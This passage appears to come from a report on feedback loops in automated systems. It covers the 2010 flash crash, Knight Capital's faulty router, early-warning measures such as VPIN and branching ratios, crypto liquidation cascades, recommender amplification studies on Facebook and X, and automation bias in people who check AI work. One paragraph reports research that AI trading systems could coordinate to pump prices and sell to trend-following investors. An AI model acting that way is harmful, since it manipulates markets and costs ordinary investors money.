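5. Some shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
6. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price, and so were most securities.

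The 9% rule created a feedback loop, because the program's own sales added to the volume that determined its next sales. Suppose that each contract it sold changed hands five times within a minute as short-term traders passed it on. Selling 100 contracts would then add 500 to the volume, and the program would sell 45 more in response, a feedback gain of 0.45. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the gain would be 1.08, and the selling would keep growing until the program ran out of contracts. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because it also rises when traders hurry to sell what they have just bought.

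The market could fail even when the fastest programs behaved as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every account that traded the E-mini and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had over the previous three days. Only the slower market makers responded differently. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. A high-frequency firm that monitored only its own program for unusual behaviour might have found nothing wrong during the crash.

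Researchers still dispute the causes. The data company Nanex argued that none of the mutual fund company's orders were for immediate execution, but a later study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half were. The US government also alleged that a trader, Navinder Sarao, contributed by placing orders he did not intend to carry out, but it is unclear how much those orders mattered.

The evidence about what ended the fall is better. CME Group, which owns the exchange, points out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, continued its steep decline. CME Group has an interest in crediting the pause, and one event can't prove that the futures needed it to recover. Still, the timing fits closely, and the pause could plausibly have helped by giving buyers time to return. For five seconds, traders could send, change or cancel orders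 but not trade, and then an auction set the new price.

### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight needed new code in its router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg.

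Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. When Knight installed the new code in late July, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

Installing the software in stages over several days did not expose the mistake, presumably because no orders used the new setting until the programme began. A staged roll-out protects a deployer only if the early stages use the new function.

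On 1 August, from about 8:01 am, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. While processing 212 small customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

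Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the fault. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

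As with other step changes, the earlier data contained no warning, but the emails showed the first sign of the fault almost an hour and a half before Knight's first large losses. Knight could have used that time without forecasting the fault if someone's job had been to read the emails and detect it.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted within about a second and contained the loss. Knight instead relied on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

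An even simpler check would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had reason to consider such checks, because in October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not review its controls more broadly.

### A warning from the flow of orders

After the flash crash, three researchers proposed a measure that they believed could have warned of it. VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, measures how one-sided trading has become. An analyst calculates it in three steps:

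1. Divide trading into "buckets" of equal volume, for example 40,000 E-mini contracts, or about a fiftieth of an average day.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, and divide the difference by the size of the bucket. With 25,000 bought and 15,000 sold, the result is 10,000/40,000 = 0.25. The direction of the difference does not matter.
3. Average the results for the last 50 buckets.

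One-sided trading may mean that some traders know something others don't. Market makers, who make money by both buying and selling, tend to lose money to these traders and may withdraw, which leaves the market without buyers. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2010) found that VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading, rose in the hours and days before the crash. The paper suggested a futures contract based on VPIN, so that market makers could manage the risk and stay in the market.

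In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) recalculated VPIN and confirmed that it rose during the day, from below 0.40 to about 0.53 just before the crash. Easley and colleagues had reported a record high two minutes before the crash began, but Andersen and Bondarenko found that the record came only afterwards. VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. An alarm set at that level would therefore have gone off on 27 days, only one of which had a flash crash. Halting trading each time would have been worthwhile only if stopping a crash saved at least 26 times the cost of a needless halt.

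Part of the rise was also an artefact of the calculation. This version of VPIN counts a whole minute's trading as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. On a quiet day, a bucket contains many buying and selling minutes that partly cancel out. When trading is so heavy that one minute fills a bucket, the bucket counts as completely one-sided even if buying and selling were nearly equal. Heavy trading therefore raises VPIN, but an analyst could have measured trading volume directly. When Andersen and Bondarenko removed this effect by grouping trades into blocks of equal volume, higher VPIN was associated with *lower* volatility.

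The reading also depends on where the first bucket begins. Andersen and Bondarenko tried 400 starting points and got values from 0.52 to 0.56 just before the crash, though none was a record.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". Their earlier paper, *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), had already introduced a different way of separating buying from selling and reported that VPIN was a useful indicator of short-term volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko also tested this version and found that its pre-crash level was even less unusual, having been exceeded on 49 earlier days.

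The VIX, an index of expected volatility calculated from option prices, generally predicted volatility much better than VPIN, but neither the VIX nor trading volume gave a clear sign of the crash. A version of VPIN that let buying and selling cancel out over time showed sellers increasingly dominating from noon in Chicago, an hour and a half before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko found this intriguing, but warned that such a measure may largely repeat what the falling price already shows.

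A single crash is a weak test of VPIN. In *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers*, Abad, Massot and Pascual (2017) tested it on 6,740 trading halts in 45 Spanish stocks from 2002 to 2013. An alarm started when VPIN reached the top 1% of a stock's history and lasted until it fell below the 85th percentile. Only 4.5 to 9.9% of halts came during an alarm, depending on the settings. More than half of the halts were responses to a jump from the last traded price, which one large order can cause, so VPIN could hardly have predicted all of them. Trading conditions were worse around halts that came during an alarm than around other halts, but earlier volatility accounted for most of the difference, so the alarms added little information.

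### How much trading is a reaction to other trading

The *branching ratio*, the market's version of feedback gain, is a more direct measure of feedback. It is the average number of further events, such as trades or price changes, that each event directly triggers. If the ratio is 0.8, one trade prompted by outside news triggers 0.8 others on average, those trigger 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 trades. Four of the five are reactions to earlier trades, so the branching ratio is also the share of trades that other trades triggered. If the ratio reached 1, activity could sustain itself without any news.

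*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated that the ratio for changes in the E-mini's price rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. The estimates suggested that automated trading had moved the market closer to instability, and that regulators could track how close it was.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) disagreed in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*. They allowed the influence of each price change to fade over days rather than minutes, and found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. On that view, automation had made reactions faster but had not increased their share. Filimonov and Sornette answered that estimates that assume such long-lasting influence can be badly biased. If people trade only on news, but more news arrives in the morning than at lunchtime, trades will cluster in the morning, and the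 method may count the cluster as a long chain of reactions. Filimonov and Sornette showed that this kind of data can produce a ratio near 1 when the true value is 0.

The dispute affects whether the ratio can be used to warn of a crash. If the ratio is always close to 1, a high value doesn't help predict when a crash is coming. If it varies, an analyst must first separate real reactions from changes in the flow of news, and the result depends on how long the analyst assumes each event's influence lasts.

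### Slowing down before stock market crashes

Stock markets have long records and several well-known crashes, so researchers have also searched them for critical slowing down. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined three US and two European share indices before major crashes, including those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none, but variance rose strongly before the crashes. Rising variance without rising autocorrelation suggests stronger shocks rather than slower recovery, so the paper concluded that the markets were probably not near a tipping point.

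They then searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index of US shares for equally strong rises in variance and found 16. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were false alarms. Nine correct signals out of 16 is impressive for a rare event, but the signals matched the crises only loosely. The signal for the 2000 crash began in December 1995, so an investor who sold at once would have waited more than four years for the crash. If a signal counts as correct when a crisis follows within five years, a signal on a randomly chosen date would have about a one in three chance of being correct, because the record contains eight crises.

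In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) got different results with shorter windows. The table shows the trends they found over the 200 trading days before each market began to fall, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall.

| Crisis | Series | Autocorrelation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
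| 1987 | S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 1997 | Hong Kong shares | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| 2000 | US technology shares | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| 2008 | Gap between bank and government interest rates | 0.49 | −0.86 |
| 2008 | VIX | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Both signals rose together only in 1987, but Guttal and colleagues had found no slowing down before that year's crash. The two papers also disagree about 2008, when variance rose in one analysis of US shares and fell in the other. A regulator watching these signals at the time would have had to choose a window without knowing which one would look right afterwards.

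### Seven cryptocurrency cascades

Daily prices may be too infrequent to reveal the feedback that drives a modern crash. Cryptocurrency exchanges publish much more frequent data, and their rules create this kind of feedback. Traders borrow to make larger bets, and when losses use up a trader's deposit, the exchange closes the position by force. Forced sales push the price down, which uses up other traders' deposits and forces more sales. On 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions this way within a few hours.

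*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studied that cascade and six others in bitcoin trading. For each, Garcia Seuma looked for rising autocorrelation in the price and in several measures of borrowing and order flow, and repeated the analysis with 39 combinations of settings. The table gives the share of combinations that showed a significant rise. Open interest is the total value of outstanding contracts.

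| Cascade | Price | Open interest | Ratio of eager buying to eager selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022, collapse of the Terra cryptocurrency | 67% | 38% | No data |
| November 2022, failure of the FTX exchange | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024, rush to repay loans in yen | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025, sudden tariff news | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025, tariffs announced on an expected date | 85% | 21% | 0% |
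| October 2025, sudden tariff news | 10% | 59% | 74% |

The price gave a signal before five cascades, but not before the two that followed sudden news. No other variable gave a signal before every cascade either. Garcia Seuma began with the October 2025 cascade, where the signal appeared in borrowing and order flow but not in the price. Someone who studied only that event would have recommended watching the wrong variables for most of the others.

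The pattern makes sense, because a market that reprices within minutes of an announcement has no gradual build-up to measure. But the cascades were divided into gradual and sudden after the results were known, and only two were sudden. The price signal may also be weaker than it looks. Overlapping windows make trends appear significant too often, and Garcia Seuma did not report how often the price shows similar trends in calm periods.

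He did make that comparison for one other pattern, using 300 ordinary periods. The *variance* of the ratio in the last column fell before all six cascades that had data, and the six falls together were very unlikely to have happened by chance. But two of them were within the normal range for ordinary periods. The pattern may help researchers understand cascades, but an exchange could not rely on it to predict the next one.

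### Protection that needs no forecast

Exchanges and trading firms can limit the damage without predicting a crash. Their main tools react to something that has already happened:

| Protection | Trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker, which pauses trading | A large price move | The fall has already begun, and linked markets may keep trading |
| Position limit | Holdings above a set amount | Every firm can stay within its limit while the market fails |
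| Order check | More orders leaving a system than its customers' orders justify | It detects only errors inside one firm |
| Kill switch, which disconnects a system from the market | A person's decision or an automatic rule | It leaves the firm with the positions it already holds |

The right tool depends on the type of failure. An automatic position limit would probably have stopped Knight's router almost at once, but it would not have prevented the flash crash, because the mutual fund company intended to sell 75,000 contracts. A limit on how far the company's program could push the price would have been more useful. Knight already rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but this was not enough, because a program can trade far too much at reasonable prices. The rule also did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble, because they had arrived before the market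 opened.

Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification* quotes a newspaper interview in which López de Prado objected that a circuit breaker "stops the infection after the infection is already widespread". His objection applies to any rule based on price. The pause in the E-mini came 13 minutes after the large sale began. But a late response that works is better than an early warning that is usually wrong, and it can still be quick. The E-mini rule reacts when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points, which was only about half a percent in 2010.

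Another objection is that circuit breakers often interrupt healthy trading. The Spanish exchange's halts averaged about one per stock per month, and each lasted at least five minutes. Such a short pause does little harm to most investors, so even a low chance of a serious crash can justify it. Abad and colleagues raise the same objection to using VPIN as a trigger. It would stop trading in many cases where nothing was wrong and miss most of the price moves that existing limits catch, so they advise against replacing price limits with it.

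Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it starts, which brings it closer. If only one market pauses, sellers can move to another. During the flash crash, shares kept falling after futures trading had paused. In June 2010, US regulators introduced brief halts for individual stocks whose prices moved too fast, and in 2012 they approved a new system of price bands.

If kill switches automatically disconnect many firms during the same fall, they protect each firm but remove buyers from the market when they are most needed. Disconnecting also doesn't undo trades. If Knight had stopped its router after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then, though much less of it. The SEC's order says technicians need clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight's staff had none and looked for the cause while the router was still trading.

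### When trading systems learn

Systems that plan or learn could create feedback on purpose. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research from the University of Pennsylvania's business school on "positive-feedback investors", who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. It concludes that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors. For example, several AI systems might buy a share, wait for the rising price to attract these investors, and then sell to them at a profit. The price would rise and collapse even though the software was working correctly.

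This finding shows what could happen and is not evidence that it has happened in a real market. If it did, a firm that monitored its own system would see good returns and no errors, and each system might stay within its position limit. An exchange or regulator would be more likely to notice because it can compare many accounts, as Kirilenko and colleagues did for the flash crash. It would need to check whether separate systems repeatedly buy before the same investors and sell to them afterwards, and whether those investors do worse than similar investors in markets where the systems do not trade.

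## Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees and learns from how people respond. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) describe a three-stage loop in which the platform collects data on what people click, rate or buy, trains a model on the data, and uses the model to choose what to show next. People can only click on what they see, so chance early responses can have a lasting effect on what the system recommends. Suppose a new user of a video site clicks on a cookery video and ignores a dull travel video. The site shows more cookery, collects more cookery clicks, and may never show this person a better travel video that they would have loved.

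The loop can change both the platform's record of a person's tastes and the tastes themselves. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated the first effect in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* because they had no access to a live platform. They started with about a million film ratings from 6,040 people and ran 20 rounds, in which simulated users accepted some recommendations and the system retrained on the results. Recommendations shifted towards films that were already popular and covered less of the catalogue. Users' profiles also moved away from their original mix of genres, and because the simulation didn't change anyone's real preferences, the profiles became increasingly misleading. The shift in profiles was larger for women, who made up 28% of the users, probably because men had supplied most of the ratings.

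### When interests run to extremes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the second effect. The model gives each person a number for every item, which can be a single video or a whole category. The number is positive for interest and negative for dislike, with no limit in either direction. A person's interests are *weakly degenerate* if their distance from where they started eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it sometimes shrinks again. They are *strongly degenerate* if that distance eventually stays above any given limit.

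The conditions for this are mild. If the platform keeps showing an item, interest in it degenerates weakly when there is a threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising further and below which it always has a chance of falling further. It degenerates strongly if each change is also limited in size and extreme interests become more extreme by at least some minimum amount on average.

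In the simplest version, each showing changes a person's interest from μ to (1 + k)μ + b, so 1 + k is the feedback gain. The interest keeps growing with exposure if k is above zero, and levels off if k is slightly below zero, perhaps because the person gets bored. In this model, the recommender can change how fast the first kind of interest grows, but it can't make the second kind grow indefinitely.

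Jiang and colleagues also simulated people who click more often on items that interest them. An interest of 1 gives a 73% chance of a click, 0 gives 50% and −1 gives 27%. Suppose each click raises interest by 0.01 and each ignored showing lowers it by 0.01. After 500 showings, someone who started at 73% will typically click more than 99% of the time, and someone who started at 27% will typically click less than 1% of the time.

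A more accurate recommender usually speeds up this degeneration, because it shows people items they already like, and their interest in those items grows as they click. In the simulation, each recommender chose 5 items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. An "oracle" that knew the person's interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two standard learning algorithms did. Random choice was slowest but did not prevent degeneration. All the others soon narrowed to the same five items.

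Accuracy is only part of the explanation. The fastest system chose the items whose appeal grew most with each click, even if the person did not yet like them best. Adding a little random noise to the oracle also sped up the process, because it sometimes led the oracle to select items with a stronger pull than those it currently ranked highest. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. A platform that adds a small amount of random exploration as a safeguard should therefore check the effect of that exploration.

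Adding new items helps by limiting how often the recommender shows any one item. Over 10,000 steps, an algorithm that tries every new item at least once largely stopped degenerating when the pool grew from 100 items to 600. Another algorithm, which explores less, needed a pool of about 50,000. None of the growth rates that Jiang and colleagues tried stopped the oracle from degenerating. Video sites constantly gain new videos, but this may not be enough if a person's interest attaches to a topic such as extreme dieting, because a thousand new videos about that topic would count as more of the same item.

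Degeneration is not necessarily harmful, because a person can become more and more interested in birdwatching and be happier for it. The model also treats items as unrelated, and Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can observe interests directly.

### Amplification in theory and on Facebook

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) dropped the assumption that items are unrelated. It studied matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each person and each item by a short list of numbers and uses the match between the two lists to predict how much the person will like the item. A click on one video therefore raises the scores of similar videos. The paper assumed that people like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. The system corrects its estimates and shows more of the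 high-scoring items, but its predictions for those items are again too low.

Under mild conditions, this process provably has only one resting point, where a person has no preferences at all, and that point is unstable. From any other starting point, the estimated preferences get stronger with every update, though the proof does not establish how fast. In simulations, people with an initial taste for problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of all items. Borderline items led them toward it. A platform that tracks only the overall share of problematic content could therefore miss a growing problem among a few users.

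The results described so far come from theory or simulation, including those that used real film ratings as a starting point. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a live test on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users who, over a week, saw an average of more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the users with the reduced scores saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

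Facebook (2021) described this as "an overall positive effect on the user experience", but the test measured interactions, which can rise even when people are worse off. The test also did not show that the feedback loop had caused the heavy exposure, since some of these users may have wanted the videos.

Real people do not follow recommendations as passively as many simulations assume. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, starts from two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations are shown increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, yet records of real users suggest that most people who reach extreme content do so in other ways, such as through links from other websites. One explanation is that most people skip extreme items, and the recommender learns to show them less. An audit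 with automated accounts can show what content a recommender might lead people to, but not how many people reach that content through recommendations.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its main feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted people to see more from friends and family, and the new ranking gave extra weight to posts likely to attract comments and reshares. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content. Some European political parties had told the company that they now posted more negative messages because these spread further.

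Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is true, but a ranking change can worsen existing divisions. However, the leaked findings mainly concerned what spread and how publishers responded, so they do not show whether the average user was better or worse off than under the old ranking.

Comments are a poor proxy for value because people also comment on things they hate. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study which found that X's feed favoured posts that clashed with users' own values, possibly because users reply to posts they dislike. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), the study covered 715 American users, and the effect was stronger among Democrats.

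The parties' response also shows how a ranking change can affect people who never experience it directly. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users can't detect this effect, because those users and the control group still draw on the same supply of posts.

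### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments with randomly assigned feeds have found small political effects or none, and little sign of any effect on well-being. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from others' feeds, or showed them less from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. The chronological feed reduced how much people used the platforms, though.

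Later researchers worked without the platforms' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X. For one group, the extension pushed down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A separate experiment with 529 people added such posts, which made participants 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale.

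Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and tested five rankings designed to improve political discussion. One favoured compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added reliable news. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to use either X's own algorithm or its chronological feed in summer 2023. The table compares the main results.

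| | Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | Stray and colleagues: average of five rankings | Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 9,386 | 1,206 |
| Length of change | 7 days | Up to 6 months | 7 weeks |
| Feelings about political parties | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | No detectable change |
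| Emotions or well-being | Less anger and sadness while reading, but not in a later survey | No detectable change in well-being | No detectable change in well-being |
| Use of the platform | No detectable change | Slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X | Higher |

A change to a recommender system can improve one outcome and worsen another. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the ranking that added news reduced polarization the most, but its users reported worse experiences on the platforms. A company's decision to keep this ranking could therefore depend on whether it tracked polarization or satisfaction. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and nearly half of those who installed the extension were not in the final sample, so the effects on a whole platform could differ.

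X's algorithm shifted political opinions but did not change polarization. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of policy and news attitudes. Whether that is a harm depends on one's politics. Of the 3,759 participants who were already using the algorithm, about half had it switched off, which had no comparable effect in the other direction. This second finding is more useful for monitoring.

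Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, mostly those of conservative activists, and that people keep following them after it is switched off. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was nine percentage points higher for people newly exposed to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. This looks like hysteresis, but the people switched onto the algorithm and the people switched off it had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may respond differently for that reason. Switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people would be a better test.

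If the explanation is right, the Meta experiments are less reassuring. They changed the feeds of existing users, who could have kept the opinions they had already formed and the accounts they already followed. A null result would then mean that removing the algorithm does not undo its effects within a few months, and would provide little evidence about whether it had any.

None of these experiments compares using a recommender with not using the platform at all. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment that paid people to leave Facebook in 2018 and found that leaving reduced political polarization. However, leaving also removes friends' posts, groups and advertisements, so the result does not isolate the effect of the feed algorithm. The evidence shows that some rankings make people angrier while they read, and that engagement data may not reveal this, but it does not establish whether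 feed algorithms do net harm.

### Sudden tipping or gradual decline

In the simplest version of the model by Jiang and colleagues, interests grow without limit once the parameter k rises above zero. This threshold is sharp, but crossing it may not look sudden, because at k = 0.001 an interest takes nearly 700 showings to double. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, preferences grow at every setting, so there is no earlier stable period in which slower recovery could give a warning.

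On real platforms, the clearest sudden changes have come from company decisions, such as adopting a new ranking formula. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and publishers may take longer. A gradual decline after such a change therefore seems more likely than a spontaneous collapse, but the feed experiments compared only a few settings and were not designed to find a threshold.

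A platform could distinguish the possibilities with four kinds of evidence:

- **Dates of ranking changes.** If an outcome jumps when the formula changes, the formula is the likely cause. A jump with no change in the software or the news would suggest a tipping point.
- **Several strengths of feedback.** The platform could randomly assign users to five levels of, say, the weight on recent clicks. A smooth curve would suggest gradual harm, while a jump between neighbouring levels would suggest a threshold.
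- **Reversal.** If outcomes stay bad after the platform restores the earlier setting for a random half of the affected users, the change shows hysteresis.
- **Individual histories.** Averages can hide sudden changes. Suppose one topic jumps from 10% to 60% of a person's feed within a week, and this happens to 10 out of 1,000 users each week. The average rises by a steady half a percentage point a week.

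Outsiders rarely have the data to detect when a recommender system turns harmful. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) calls for records of what the system recommended, how people reacted and how it retrained on their reactions, round by round. Researchers usually do not even know how often a platform retrains. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes open platforms such as Bluesky as an opportunity, because independent researchers can change the recommender itself. However, results from Bluesky may not apply to a video app with a billion users.

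### What a platform could monitor

The X results suggest that a long-term hold-out should include new users, because the algorithm has not yet influenced which accounts they follow. From their first day, one group could have a chronological feed and another a frozen version of the recommender. Both groups should keep these feeds well beyond the three months that users take to adapt. To detect changes in what people post, the platform would also need to vary the ranking across whole communities that see few of each other's posts, such as separate language groups.

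The platform should regularly survey a random sample of users about their experience, including people who have cut back or left, and investigate when engagement rises but satisfaction falls. The timing of the surveys matters, because Piccardi and colleagues detected changes in anger and sadness with short surveys in the feed but not with a survey after the experiment.

A platform that surveys its users should also sample people rather than visits. A survey that appears after every hundred posts will mostly reach heavy users, whose preferences can differ from most people's. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

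**Diversity for each user.** A simple measure of how varied a user's viewing is is the effective number of topics, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of viewing that each topic receives. If a user's viewing is split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four topics, the effective number is 1/0.30 = 3.3. If the split changes to 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the number falls to 1.5. The platform should calculate this for each person, because each user can narrow to a different topic while viewing across the whole site stays just as varied. It should also track how many users see a large share of risky content, as Facebook did with its 25% threshold. A narrow feed may reflect a hobby the user enjoys, so the measure is most useful alongside the satisfaction survey.

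**Recovery after a burst of random items.** This method borrows the recovery test from research on critical slowing down. Suppose a video site picks 2,000 users whose favourite topic normally fills about 60% of their feeds. For one day, it shows a random half of them randomly chosen videos that have passed the usual safety filters. The normal ranking then resumes, updated with that day's clicks. The next day, the favourite topic fills 40% of this group's feeds and 60% of the other group's, a gap of 20 percentage points. The table shows how the gap might close in January and again in July.

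| Days after the burst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Fraction left each day | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in January | 20 | 14 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 days |
| Gap in July | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 9.5 days |

If the site retrains daily, the fraction of the gap left from one day to the next estimates the feedback gain. A rise in the gain from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the eventual effect of a lasting disturbance, such as misleading thumbnails that skew the feed slightly every day. With 1,000 users in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in shares between users, the standard error of each gap is about 0.9 points, which is small enough to tell the two months apart by the third day.

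Fast and slow recoveries can each be good or bad. A feed that recovers within hours may be resistant to manipulation, or it may be keeping the person in a pattern they would like to escape. A slow recovery may mean that stray clicks have too much influence, or that people enjoyed the random videos and the system learned something useful. Asking people would help to distinguish these cases. The random day also gives the platform data that isn't skewed by its earlier recommendations, and Chen and colleagues list collecting such data as a way to break the feedback loop.

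None of the feed experiments described here measured this recovery time. A platform that wants to use it would first need to repeat the test over several months to learn how much recovery time normally varies, then check whether it lengthens before satisfaction declines.

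## People who rely on automation

Deployers often depend on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. That person's habits and skills can change over months even if the software doesn't, and this can cancel the system's benefit. For example, a pharmacy might use an AI to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs and have a pharmacist review its verdicts. A *complacent* pharmacist approves the verdicts with little or no checking. *Automation bias* is a tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. A pharmacist with this bias might read a note about a patient's kidney disease and still accept the AI's verdict that the prescription is safe. *Deskilling* is a loss of ability through lack of practice. After two years of relying on the AI, the pharmacist might no longer remember which drugs interact.

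Complacency and automation bias cause harm when the AI is wrong. Deskilling makes the AI's errors harder to recognise, and it also causes harm when the AI is unavailable.

### How a better AI can let more errors through

Suppose the AI is wrong about 10% of prescriptions and the pharmacist catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of prescriptions go out with a mistake. A new version is wrong about 5%, but the pharmacist has come to trust it and catches only 40% of its errors, so 3% of prescriptions now do.

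| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Old AI | New AI, same checking | New AI, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the pharmacist catches | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Whether the new version does harm depends on how many errors the pharmacist would miss without it. If that number is 25, the old AI prevented five errors and the new one adds five. The new AI's effect reaches zero when the catch rate falls to 50%, with no sudden change at that point.

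Checking less can also increase trust, because people notice fewer errors and then see even less reason to check. With the old AI, the pharmacist noticed 80 errors in every 1,000 prescriptions. With the new one and less checking, the pharmacist notices 20, so the AI seems four times as reliable although it is only twice as reliable.

Checking an AI's work less can be a reasonable choice for the person who does the checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models someone for whom checking takes effort but always reveals the right answer. This person checks only when the risk of an AI error outweighs the effort. If the effort is as unwelcome as a 10% risk of a mistake, the person checks every case from an AI that has a 12% chance of being wrong, and makes no mistakes. With a better AI that has an 8% chance of being wrong, the person checks nothing and gets 8% of cases wrong. In this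 model, mistakes happen only when the AI is good enough that people stop checking it but still imperfect. In a pharmacy, most of the harm from those mistakes falls on the patients.

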